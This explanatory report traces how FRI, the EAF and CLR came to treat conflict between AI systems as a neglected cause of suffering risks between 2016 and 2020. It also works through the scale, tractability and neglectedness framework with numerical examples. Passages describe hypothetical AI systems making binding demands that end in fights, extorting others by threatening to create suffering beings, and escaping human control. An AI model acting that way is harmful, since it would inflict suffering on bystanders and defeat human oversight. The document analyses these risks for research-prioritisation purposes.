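# How suffering-risk organizations judged AI alignment crowded and conflict between AI systems neglected, 2016–2020

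## The organizations, suffering risks and two ways advanced AI could go wrong

The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was a small group that researched ways to prevent extreme suffering in the far future. Between 2016 and 2020 it shifted its research towards conflict between advanced AI systems, partly because it thought few others worked on that problem. Alignment, a better-known problem in AI safety, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. FRI treated conflict as a separate problem that could remain even if alignment succeeded.

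### FRI, EAF and CLR

FRI began in July 2013 and was at first run entirely by volunteers, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page. Brian Tomasik, who wrote essays on ethics, animal welfare and AI with a focus on suffering, helped found it. During the period this report covers, FRI was a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity with its legal seat in Basel, Switzerland. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where their money and time do the most good. In a planning post covering 2018, EAF described itself as a Berlin-based organization that also raised money for other charities and built up the movement in German-speaking countries.

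The EAF moved to London in late 2019. On 6 March 2020 it announced that FRI would become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and that it would keep the EAF name only for its legal entities. The first reason listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) was a change of strategy, because the staff now wanted to build a community of researchers working on suffering risks. The old name also seemed "confusing and grandiose" for so small a group, the United Kingdom restricts the use of the word "institute", and people could easily confuse the EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The staff left the word "suffering" out of the new name because they had found that academics associated it with direct charity or activism.

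FRI was therefore the EAF's research project, and the two combined their work on suffering risks under the name CLR. CLR became an independent British charity at the end of 2021, and the EAF has been in formal liquidation since December 2024. According to its *About us* page, CLR now focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them.

### What counts as a suffering risk

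The idea of suffering risks grew out of the older idea of existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that a civilization, like a person, could meet a fate worse than death. They cited published estimates that a single star might support 10^25 minds and that humanity might one day settle tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed "all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor called the risk of severe suffering on that scale a suffering risk, or s-risk.

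That yardstick was awkward, because a big enough future exceeds it even if nearly everyone in it is happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the example of a future with 10^25 unhappy beings and 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, and it counts as a suffering risk. In November 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) opened a grant fund for reducing such risks and described them as "worst-case". A commenter on the foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* quoted the example and objected that this would be "a pretty amazing outcome", not something to prevent. One of the fund's managers replied that the foundation was already thinking of changing the definition. He suggested the term should refer only to the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the future's expected suffering.

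The revised definition describes an s-risk as the risk of an event that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are large compared with expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the average of the possible amounts, weighted by their probability, and it includes only suffering that people's actions can influence. The earlier definition compared the amount with suffering in Earth's past.

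The organization debated the change in 2018 and 2019 but seems to have adopted it slightly later. In December 2019 the EAF posted the preface to a new research agenda, and a commenter reported that the foundation was still deliberating about the definition. The new wording was announced in a later comment. CLR then put that wording into older texts, so the 2016 essay now contains a definition it did not originally have. *S-risks* (Daniel 2017), a talk given on behalf of FRI, has the new definition at the top and the old one further down.

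Another commenter on the fund's launch pointed out that the new definition is also flawed because, read literally, it would exclude a near-certain catastrophe. Expected future suffering already includes nearly all the suffering such an event would cause, so its arrival would add little. The commenter suggested comparing the future with the event to the future without it, and asking whether the difference is large relative to expected suffering. This is surely what CLR meant. Even then, an event can stop being an s-risk merely because people come to think some unrelated and larger disaster is more likely.

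How much weight s-risks deserve depends on moral views, and FRI's belonged to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes views on which suffering counts for more, but a much larger amount of good can make up for it, from views on which no amount of good makes up for certain kinds of suffering. Sotala and Gloor also include the view that helping people who exist matters more than creating new happy people, and the view that happiness is just the absence of suffering. Suffering-focused ethics is usually contrasted with classical utilitarianism, which counts 10^20 happy lives as exactly as good as 10^20 miserable lives are bad. A classical utilitarian could therefore accept a great deal of suffering if it came with even more happiness. CLR states its own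 values fairly mildly, saying that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". Almost any moral view gives some reason to avoid s-risks, but the suffering-focused views matter when work on s-risks competes for money and researchers with, say, work on preventing human extinction.

### Malevolence, accident and conflict

The December 2019 preface, which now carries the Center on Long-Term Risk's name, listed malevolence, accident and conflict as three ways s-risks might come about. Daniel had described the same three in 2017, with examples.

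Malevolence means that someone powerful wants others to suffer, out of sadism or hatred. Daniel thought it very unlikely that people would build an AI with suffering as its goal, and attributed only a tiny part of the overall worry to evil intent.

AI could cause suffering by accident, without anyone wanting it and perhaps without anyone noticing. The first artificial minds capable of suffering might have no way to communicate, so their makers could hurt very large numbers of them without realizing it. Or an AI system with a goal unrelated to suffering, such as making paperclips, might run detailed simulations full of sentient beings because the results help it achieve that goal. One response to such cases is to develop fail-safe measures, which aim to reduce suffering if people lose control of a system. The EAF's grant fund listed this kind of work among its top priorities.

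In a conflict, agents compete for the same resources and do things that leave them worse off overall. Daniel argued that conflict can produce suffering "even if everyone disvalues suffering", and he cited most wars as evidence. The EAF chose conflict as the subject of its agenda, partly, it said, because the topic was neglected.

### Why obedient systems might still fight

Alignment research, as the term is used here, tries to prevent a single AI system from doing something other than what its makers intend. Conflict between AI systems is a different failure, because it can happen even when every system does what its makers intend.

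An example with invented numbers shows how. Two companies each build an AI system, and the systems have to divide a resource worth 100. Each company wants as large a share as it can get, and its system faithfully pursues that aim. Each system can hold back and take whatever split the other will agree to, or it can irrevocably commit to demanding 70. Neither can see the other's choice before making its own. If both hold back, each gets 50. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other takes the remaining 30, which is better than fighting. If both commit, their demands add up to 140 and neither can back down, so they fight, which destroys most of the resource and leaves each with 10.

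| | System B holds back | System B commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **System A holds back** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 70 |
| **System A commits to 70** | A gets 70, B gets 30 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

By committing, A gains 20 if B holds back (70 instead of 50) and loses 20 if B also commits (10 instead of 30). So A does better on average by committing whenever it thinks the chance that B will commit is below one half. If A puts that chance at 40 per cent, committing is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 70 = 46 on average and holding back is worth 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 50 = 42, so A commits. B, with the same estimate, also commits, and both end up with 10.

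Both companies would have preferred the even split to what happened, and either would even have preferred to take the 30. This is a bargaining failure, meaning that the parties missed an agreement they would all have preferred. In later work, the Center on Long-Term Risk defined costly conflict in the same way and connected it to an old puzzle about war, which is why intelligent and rational parties would ever choose something that leaves them all worse off. In the example, uncertainty about the other side together with the ability to make binding commitments is enough to cause this.

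More obedience would not help, because system A and system B each did what its own makers wanted, given what it knew. Changing how the systems deal with each other would help. For example, each could check the other's commitments before making its own, or make commitments that lapse if the other side has made one too.

The two failures partly overlap. CLR wrote that successful alignment would remove many of the causes of conflict, such as unintended aggressive preferences that a system picks up in training. The example also assumes that the system's makers are content to let it gamble, and a system faithful to more cautious people might hold back. Still, CLR concluded that alignment was not sufficient to prevent such conflict. DiGiovanni claims more broadly that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. Some at the EAF also worried that alignment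 work could backfire through "near misses", in which an attempt to give a system human values gets them slightly wrong, with very bad results.

### Threats against someone who cares about suffering

In the example, the fight only wastes resources, but a conflict could also produce suffering on a vast scale through threats. Someone making a threat has to aim at something the target cares about, such as money. If the target cares about the suffering of others, wherever it occurs, the threat can be to create beings who suffer unless the target gives in. The 2016 essay had already described this as a possible extortion tactic in a conflict where only one side is compassionate.

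The person or system making the threat need not enjoy suffering and may only want the victim to comply. Daniel illustrated this with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which an operator wants a digital copy of a human mind to run a household. When she refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she lives through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds.

If the target gives in, nobody suffers, but the target loses something and shows that threats work. The target therefore has good reason to adopt a policy of never giving in. The threatener has good reason to commit to carrying out the threat, because an empty threat gets nothing. If both sides stick to these policies, the threatener carries out the threat, much as the two demands for 70 ended in a fight. Unlike in that fight, the harm falls on beings who had no part in the dispute. The threatener also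 chose that harm because the target finds it so terrible, whereas accidental suffering is a by-product of some other aim.

This was the core of the EAF's case for studying conflict. The EAF wrote in its preface that threats by powerful AI agents, or by people using AI, against altruistic values "may be among the largest sources of expected suffering", but it gave no probability. The argument also gives a second reason why alignment would not be enough for a group with these concerns, because an extortionist can use such threats against an AI system that fully shares its makers' compassion.

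A reviewer of the agenda for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, found this part of the reasoning plausible. He argued that an AI system indifferent to people has little reason to make them suffer when it could do without them, and that the most plausible exception he could see was threats that are carried out. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that if a civilization spread across galaxies spent 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations of nature or very realistic video games that contained suffering beings, the total suffering would meet the original definition of an s-risk without any conflict. The reviewer replied that he should have said "the biggest kinds of s-risks", those with widespread optimization for suffering. The case for putting conflict first is thus much stronger if only the very worst outcomes count, as the fund manager had proposed in 2018,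 than if every future with more suffering than Earth's past counts.

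## What it means to call a problem neglected

Whether preventing an outcome is the best use of someone's time depends on more than how bad the outcome would be. Daniel illustrated this in 2017 with an argument he considered unsound: the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, s-risks are the worst risks, so the best thing to do is to prevent s-risks. The argument leaves out how likely s-risks are, how much anyone can do about them and how many people are already trying to prevent them. Effective altruists commonly compare problems by their scale (which can include likelihood), tractability and neglectedness.

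### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The framework began as a way to choose causes for large donors. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, planned to ask of each cause what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. It wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic money and attention for their importance and tractability. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (May 2014), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky listed the factors as importance, tractability and crowdedness. He treated them as rough judgments. His team thought it could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important or a relatively unimportant one, but could say little more with confidence.

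The mathematics came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In December 2014 Cotton-Barratt modeled the value of research on a problem of unknown difficulty, and found that his formula split into three terms that matched the informal factors, though he had not set out to reproduce them. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours then built a scoring system on his work, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the three factors as a product:

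good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person)

These terms are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The share solved and the percentage increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra person. Suppose that solving a whole problem is worth 1,000 units of good, that 50 people work on it, and that a 1 per cent larger workforce would solve another 0.1 per cent of it. Each per cent solved is worth 10 units, and one more person makes the workforce 2 per cent larger. The extra person therefore does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good.

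80,000 Hours at first scored tractability by qualitative judgment. In 2017 it redefined tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, a change it announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*. It also began counting only resources that people devote to a problem on purpose, because it had found accidental contributions impractical to measure.

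### The logarithmic rule

The product is true by definition, so using it to predict anything requires an assumption about how progress depends on effort. People usually assume that every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress, so progress grows with the logarithm of resources. If R is the number of people working on a problem, the share they solve is a × ln R plus a constant, where a measures tractability. If solving the whole problem is worth S, the good done is S × a × ln R, again plus a constant. If we write k for S × a, the value of a little extra work is the slope of k × ln R, which is k/R. Here k combines scale and tractability, and dividing by R accounts for crowding. So, as 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says, if two problems are similar in scale, the one with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder to make progress on.

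In an invented example, a hundred people work on problem A and five work on problem B. Each problem has its own value of k. The 101st person on A adds k × ln(101/100), or about 0.00995 × k, and the sixth person on B adds k × ln(6/5), or about 0.182 × k. If the two values of k are equal, the sixth person on B adds about 18 times as much as the 101st on A. (The formula k/R gives 20 times because it describes a very small addition, and one person is a large addition to a team of five.) B is the better choice unless its k is less than about one eighteenth of A's.

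| B's k as a share of A's | Sixth person on B compared with 101st on A | Size at which B loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 times as much | about 100 people |
| One fifth | 3.7 times as much | about 20 people |
| One tenth | 1.8 times as much | about 10 people |
| One thirtieth | 0.6 times as much | about 3 people |

The advantage can disappear after a few more people join B. If B's k is a tenth of A's, the sixth to tenth people each do more good on B, but the eleventh would do more good on A.

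80,000 Hours would not treat an eighteenfold difference in headcount between A and B as decisive. Its scores add two points for every factor of ten, so the difference is worth about 2.6 points. It regards a total difference of three points or less as closer to a toss-up, and wants four before it has reasonable confidence. It also assumes that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise, and this assumption would shrink B's lead to two points.

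Two problems' values of k can differ because of scale, which can vary enormously, or tractability, which often varies less, at least if nobody knows how hard the problems are. In Cotton-Barratt's model, tractability is roughly p / ln(y/z), where z is the total effort so far, y is some larger total, and p is the chance of a solution by the time effort reaches y. If there is an even chance of success by the time effort has grown tenfold, tractability is 0.5/2.3, or 0.22. If effort has to grow a thousandfold for the same chance, it is 0.5/6.9, or 0.07. Needing a hundred times more work therefore cuts tractability only to a third. A low p reduces it far more, because tractability is proportional to p. If A and B differed only in headcount and p, B would lose its lead once its chance of success fell below about an eighteenth of A's.

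All this assumes that benefit grows with the logarithm of the work done. In a separate essay on research fields, Cotton-Barratt argued that this should hold approximately when a field contains many problems whose difficulty varies widely, when hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and when no single discovery is worth far more than the others. If a field has ten problems that take a year of work each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred, researchers who start with the easiest will spend 10 years on the first ten, 100 on the next ten and 1,000 on the last ten. Each batch brings the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

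He also tried a case where researchers work on everything in parallel. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, extra work was still about 70 per cent as productive after 2,000 units of effort as after 1,000. The logarithmic rule implied 50 per cent, so crowding mattered less in his model than under the rule. With 200 such problems, the result came close to the rule. 80,000 Hours cites work by four economists who found diminishing returns in crop yields, medicine and computer chips, but it concedes that the exact shape of the curve is harder to know.

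### Few people, compared with what?

A hundred people is a tiny workforce for a global problem, and A looks crowded only in comparison with B, which has five. People also call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt said he preferred "uncrowdedness" because he meant only that few people were looking at the problem. A problem can have few people working on it without deserving more. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra person does equally well on either problem when the two headcounts are in the same ratio as the two values of k. If B's k is a thirtieth of A's, then B already has more than its share with five people.

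Cotton-Barratt distinguished between the total resources a problem should receive and the value of adding a little more. He compared problems to places with gold in the ground. The first prospector might go to a small deposit that is easy to dig, and the next ten to a much larger one. Which deposit has priority depends on whether someone is placing one prospector or all eleven. A small organization usually has only a few people to place, so the value of adding a little more is the relevant measure.

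The boundaries of a problem also affect how neglected it looks. If 100 people are spread evenly across a problem with ten equal parts, each part has ten people and looks ten times less crowded, but solving that part is worth a tenth as much. These two changes cancel as long as the headcount and the scale refer to the same thing. Someone who uses the headcount of the part and the scale of the whole overrates the part tenfold. 80,000 Hours warns against this mismatch, and adds that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. Some narrow problems are still better to work on than the broad ones that contain them, and 80,000 Hours thinks this is true of malaria within global health.

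A crowded problem can still contain neglected approaches. Karnofsky gave the example of a policy area with much academic research but little work by think tanks. People may also be working on a problem without aiming at it. Few scientists try directly to prevent aging, but 80,000 Hours thinks that most progress against it probably comes from the rest of biomedical research. The organization leaves such indirect work out of its headcount and instead lowers the problem's tractability score, because it expects others to have already tried many of the promising ideas. An analyst who leaves indirect work out of both measures will overestimate the value of joining. Daniel distinguished general AI safety work, some of which reduces s-risks as a side effect, from work aimed specifically at s-risks, which he thought was more neglected.

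Some problems attract few people because most people do not care much about the harm. 80,000 Hours considers this an especially good sign for those who do care, and cites an argument that someone who values a thing ten times as much as the average person should expect about ten times the impact from working on it. That impact is measured by the person's own values, so a classical utilitarian and someone with a suffering-focused ethic could agree on how many people work on each problem and still disagree about which one to choose. Even if a group is alone in its reason for wanting some research done, others may be doing the same research for other reasons.

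### Neglect now and neglect later

A count of the people working on a problem now leaves out what earlier workers learned. For a problem that needs a single solution, such as finding a malaria vaccine, 80,000 Hours says that the relevant figure is all the resources ever spent on it. A field with five people may be new, or hundreds may have already tried and left. Easy ideas are much more likely to be untouched in the new field.

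A field's future growth also matters. Cotton-Barratt considered the case where other people will keep working on a problem whatever a newcomer does. The newcomer then mostly brings the solution forward, and how far depends on the size of the field when it solves the problem. Suppose B has five people working on it today but will have 200 in the year they solve it. An extra year of one person's work today would bring the solution forward by one two-hundredth of a year, or less than two days. If the field stayed at five people, the same work would bring it forward by 73 days.

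Not every growing field should count as crowded. If funding grows at a steady rate and nobody knows how hard the problem is, the result of Cotton-Barratt's formula depends mainly on current spending and hardly at all on the growth rate, because the solution may come while the field is still small. He used the formula to estimate that each extra dollar spent on nuclear fusion would bring about $22 of benefit, guessing that research cost $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there was an even chance of success by the time cumulative spending reached 100 times the total so far. Neglect is a weaker argument when people expect a sudden boom in funding and the solution is unlikely to come before it.

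The model also assumes that newcomers do not change what others do. Cotton-Barratt thought that early work could draw people in by showing that a problem is worthwhile, or lead other funders to spend less by using up the best opportunities. A very small field may have more to gain from the first effect. If so, an early researcher's main value could be in attracting later ones.

### Where the rule is weakest

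The logarithmic rule cannot hold when R is very small. As R approaches zero, k/R grows without limit, so the first person to work on any problem would achieve an infinite amount. Cotton-Barratt warned that the approximation can break down at the beginning or end of a field. According to 80,000 Hours, returns can increase when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, meaning that each newcomer achieves more than the one before. A lone researcher may have no one to check a proof or build on a result, and a sixth colleague may make the other five more productive. B is below that threshold and A is right at it, so the figure of 18 comes from the range where the rule is least reliable. The rule also leaves out one value of early work, which is that it helps people find out whether the problem is more soluble than they thought.

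MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, pointed out that a small workforce is a reason to join only if returns diminish. If a problem takes 50 years of work and each year solves 2 per cent of it, the fortieth year is worth as much as the first, so the number of people already working on it makes no difference. They suggested considering what they called leverage instead, which is the progress from a little extra work now relative to the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem. Leverage is high when easy gains remain. If returns diminish, easy gains tend to remain while few people are working on the problem, but a small workforce does not prove that they do.

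Some problems need a minimum number of people. If B yields nothing until ten people work on it together, a sixth person achieves nothing by joining alone, but five who join at once make the full result possible. A donor who can fund five posts should therefore judge them as a block. A known threshold of ten overturns the logarithmic rule, but the rule holds again when the threshold is deeply uncertain. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) considers a problem that yields nothing until it is solved, and assumes that the effort required could lie anywhere between two bounds, with equal probability for each doubling. Raising total effort from five units to six then increases the chance of success by ln(6/5) divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the bounds. If the bounds are 1 and 1,000, that is 0.182/6.9, or about 2.6 percentage points.

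Finally, people may ignore a problem because nothing can be done about it. Almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, and a working one would be very valuable, but Cotton-Barratt used them as an example of what not to work on. The formula accounts for this, since a hopeless problem has a k of about zero. But an outsider rarely knows k, and the small headcount is itself some evidence that k is low. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only if others have stayed away for bad reasons. It suggests checking whether markets, governments or other altruists are likely to solve the problem, and whether the field is new or falls between two disciplines, where academics tend to overlook things.

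If A and B have the same k except for some chance that B is hopeless, that chance has to exceed about 94 per cent before A becomes the better choice. If B had 50 people instead of five, a chance of about 50 per cent would be enough. B can therefore be the better choice even when it is probably hopeless, but only if the gap in headcounts is more than about twofold.

This calculation assumes that B is no less valuable in the cases where it turns out to be soluble. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates the danger with an example. A coin toss decides whether a box contains a nearly impossible puzzle worth $1,000 or a trivial one worth $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about one half, so multiplying them values an attempt at $250. An attempt is really worth about $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost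 nobody can solve. A research problem could be like this if its most important version were also its least tractable one. Dickens (2016) argued more generally in *Evaluation frameworks* that the three factors matter only as a proxy for the good that an extra contribution would do. Where someone can estimate that good directly, for example from what a specific project would change, the estimate should count for more than the headcount.

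## What the organizations said about neglect between 2016 and 2020

FRI, the EAF and CLR repeatedly called their work neglected between 2016 and 2020, but the meaning changed. At first they compared suffering risks with human extinction, which they thought got much more attention. By December 2019 they were comparing conflict between AI systems with other possible sources of suffering risks. They didn't give a count of researchers in either case, or compare conflict with alignment.

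### Fail-safe measures

In June 2016, Lukas Gloor, a researcher at FRI, argued in *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) that fail-safe measures against the worst AI outcomes were neglected. He first described how much has to go right in what he called classical AI safety. The right group has to build the first superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people), work out how to give it values, describe those values well enough, and protect the system against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor hoped the people already working on this would succeed, but he thought some people should concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes instead. He wrote that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes should be easier than reaching one very specific good one.

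Gloor gave conflict only a small place in the report. He described AI systems that faithfully pursue their makers' bad goals, systems that have almost the right values, and systems that nobody controls. Warfare was the last of three items under uncontrolled AI, after robot workers that might suffer and simulations of evolution that might contain sentient beings. He meant wars between AI systems that spread through space from different starting points, meet, and fight over resources. He proposed no research specifically on preventing such wars.

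Gloor compared how neglected two kinds of work were. The first was spreading better values and encouraging people with different values to cooperate, which FRI and others in effective altruism had already thought about a great deal. The second was solving the problems behind the worst near misses first, so that later progress in AI safety would be less likely to cause them. This seemed to him "comparatively more neglected". He cited no survey or list of projects, so the comparison rests on his impressions as a member of a small community.

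Fail-safe measures are only a part of AI safety, so the smaller number of people working on them is not by itself a reason to prefer them. But if the worst outcomes are easier to avoid, each person can expect to make more progress. Gloor also explained that FRI had come to the subject late because it had been preoccupied with whether AI safety as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering, when it could have been looking for useful parts of it.

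FRI first published Gloor's report with the subtitle "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention". The copy that carries CLR's name has a milder subtitle, "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures", but the opening claims about neglect are the same. FRI's old, undated mission page, *Our Mission*, had a similar emphasis. In it, Gloor described safety mechanisms against dystopian outcomes as one of the most promising interventions FRI had found. He thought international cooperation might offer others, but he did not single out conflict between AI systems.

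### Suffering risks compared with extinction

By September 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor had argued that suffering risks as a whole were neglected, in an essay that the Center on Long-Term Risk still publishes with the subtitle "A Neglected Priority". They argued that people who discuss humanity's long-term future usually consider only extinction and utopia, and overlook futures in which humanity survives but suffering is vast. As evidence, they quoted the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which at the time described its subject as "human extinction-level risks", and an article by the journalist Ross Andersen that also treated existential risk as a matter of extinction.

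Much of their case was psychological. People tend to overestimate the chance of good events and to believe what they want to be true. Thinking about vast suffering every day is demotivating and can lead to depression, whereas working towards a utopia is inspiring. Preventing extinction also appeals to people's wish to save themselves and their families, but s-risks lie in the distant future and may involve strange or small minds that attract little empathy. The essay does not measure how much these tendencies affected anyone's choice of research.

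If these explanations are right, the neglect is encouraging, because bias is a bad reason to avoid working on s-risks. But people can also avoid the work because they disagree about its importance. Althaus and Gloor reported that some notable effective altruists expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. They thought this ratio was far too high, given how little anyone knows about the future. But if the optimists were right and valued happiness and suffering equally, it was reasonable for them to give s-risks less attention.

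Althaus and Gloor wrote that only their own organization had made s-risks its main focus. This is the only count in the essay, and it leaves out other work they thought was significant. In a footnote, they added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that researched AI alignment, and the Future of Humanity Institute also "put significant effort into reducing s-risks" and had helped to identify them. Althaus and Gloor considered s-risks a very small share of all work on the long-term future, but they gave no figure for that share or for the total.

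They reasoned that because the area was neglected, several easy opportunities probably remained, so more research should be especially valuable. This is the usual argument from diminishing returns. They also made an argument from tractability, much like the one in Gloor's report, that steering away from very bad outcomes might take less control over the future than achieving a utopia, which requires people to get nearly everything right.

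Some of the essay's wording is later than 2016. The page lists its last edit as August 2019, but it uses the name the organization took in 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk. An older copy of the summary, without that name, has "astronomical quantities of suffering" where the current one has "cosmically significant amounts". Both versions refer to the neglectedness of these risks. The footnote about MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute is harder to date. It ends by describing the organization as filling an important niche with plenty of room for others, and Daniel used almost the same words about FRI in 2017, so the idea probably dates back to at least then.

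Daniel described the neglect more cautiously than the essay's subtitle did. In a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, he said that work on s-risks was "clearly not totally neglected", since some of the work at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute arguably reduced them too. Still, he thought s-risks got much less attention than extinction risks, and less than they deserved. He had seen people treat existential risk and extinction risk as the same thing, and he knew of no organization in effective altruism besides his own that explicitly focused on s-risks.

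Daniel used a toy example to show why general safety work might leave gaps. Suppose researchers could guarantee that a superintelligence would shut itself down after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction, since the system would have time to kill everyone first, but it would end suffering that might otherwise last for millions of years. A researcher worried mainly about extinction would have little reason to work on such a mechanism. Daniel thought there might be easy gains of this sort because existing work on existential risks was not designed to reduce s-risks.

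Daniel also described the growth of AI safety but did not suggest that it had become crowded. He said that nearly everyone had ridiculed or misrepresented worries about superintelligence ten years earlier, and that by 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing a book on the subject. He took this as a sign that a strange-sounding cause could win support if it had good arguments, and hoped that s-risks might do the same. He did not rate conflict as more or less neglected than malevolence or accident.

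### Gloor's caution about alignment

Gloor set out his view of alignment most fully in a long 2018 essay. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* lists it first among three texts it recommends for an overview of the organization's strategy. Gloor wrote the essay for people with what he called downside-focused views, which in practice recommend making bad things less likely. Whether a view is downside-focused depends partly on facts, so someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally could hold one if there were good reason to expect a terrible future. Given what he expected of the future, Gloor roughly counted a view as downside-focused if it treated preventing extreme suffering as at least 100, or perhaps 1,000, times as important as creating extreme happiness.

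He first considered extinction risks other than AI, and found work on them unpromising for downside-focused people. He thought a large catastrophe from biotechnology or nuclear war had an 80 to 93 per cent chance of only delaying space settlement, because survivors would probably rebuild civilization. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make space settlement about 10 to 20 per cent more likely, which would also raise the risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. He tentatively thought the benefit to global stability would not make up for this. He wrote that downside-focused people should nevertheless not increase extinction risks, and should look for ways to reduce suffering that people with other values could support.

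AI was the exception, because a superintelligence that escaped human control would probably settle space itself. If it did not care about suffering, it might cause a great deal by accident. One with compassionate goals would give up some efficiency to avoid this. It might run fewer or coarser simulations, or build less efficient robots if they were happier. Successful alignment could prevent most of the suffering that an AI-controlled future would otherwise contain.

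Gloor's doubts came from near misses, in which an AI system is almost aligned but causes more suffering than an unaligned one would. An AI with a distorted version of human values may create huge numbers of sentient beings, because people value sentient life, while an AI with a random goal may have little use for them. If its makers told it to create as many happy minds as possible but misunderstood happiness, it might fill galaxies with minds in miserable conditions. If they fixed its definition of suffering too early and left out some kinds of mind, it could produce simulated animals for their beauty, or characters for virtual reality games, regardless of whether they suffered.

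Gloor also included under this heading some outcomes in which the technical work succeeds. The people in control might have hateful values, and a perfectly obedient AI would carry them out. Or an AI with good values might compete with unaligned systems that threaten to do things it considers terrible unless it gives up its resources. His discussion of alignment dealt with conflict mainly here.

Most failed attempts at alignment, he thought, would involve about as much suffering as an ordinary unaligned AI, but a few might be bad enough to affect the overall average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaligned AI causes 100 units of suffering, a successfully aligned one causes 1, and one of the worst near misses causes 10,000. Alignment work turns some futures with an unaligned AI into successes and a few into the worst near misses. Its average effect on suffering in the futures it changes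 depends on how often it produces one of these near misses.

| Share of changed futures that become the worst near misses | Average change in suffering per changed future |
|---|---|
| None | 99 less |
| 0.5 per cent | 49 less |
| 1 per cent | 1 more |
| 2 per cent | 101 more |

In the last row, 98 per cent of the changed futures improve by 99 units and 2 per cent get worse by 9,900, so alignment work increases suffering on average by 0.02 × 9,900 − 0.98 × 99, or about 101 units. If a safeguard reduced the share of disasters from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the same work would do good on average. People who also care a lot about creating a happy future would see another benefit in alignment work, which is partly why Gloor thought the tradeoff was probably favorable for people who care about utopia as much as about preventing very bad futures.

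He judged alignment "probably positive" overall for downside-focused people, with high variance. He expected the field to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they took strong precautions. He favored systems that let people correct them, and he did not want early, imperfect systems to attempt a full specification of human values. He thought it might be safer to build a system with limited effects first, use it to prevent arms races, and leave the harder questions for later. He also thought research on bargaining and decision theory at MIRI and elsewhere could be highly effective, and he rated work on AI policy and strategy very highly.

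The argument from near misses doesn't depend on how many people work on alignment. If the field were only crowded, another researcher would still do some good, though less than they would elsewhere. But if near misses are bad and likely enough, a researcher who chooses the wrong approach does harm even if the field is tiny. If half of all alignment researchers left, the argument from crowding would become weaker, while the argument from near misses would stay much the same.

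Gloor expected many alignment researchers to move, without encouragement, towards approaches that protect against the worst failures, because several layers of protection are sensible when a problem is unfamiliar. This would make such work less neglected over time. But he noted that once researchers had dealt with the obvious dangers, someone who mainly wants a flourishing future would have more useful things to do, while a downside-focused person would still think it extremely important to reduce a very small risk further. This is a good reason to expect a gap between the two groups eventually, but it is little evidence of how large the gap was in 2018.

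Gloor last updated the essay in July 2021, and it now contains the newer definition of s-risks, so some of its wording dates from after 2018.

### Conflict compared with other sources of suffering

Late in 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation published its plans for 2019, in which it still regarded s-risks as a whole as the neglected subject. It told donors that supporting the foundation might make sense if they thought s-risks were "particularly neglected in EA given their expected tractability", meaning neglected compared with other causes in the effective altruism (EA) movement. The foundation also mentioned pessimism about the future as a reason to donate, but considered neglect the stronger reason.

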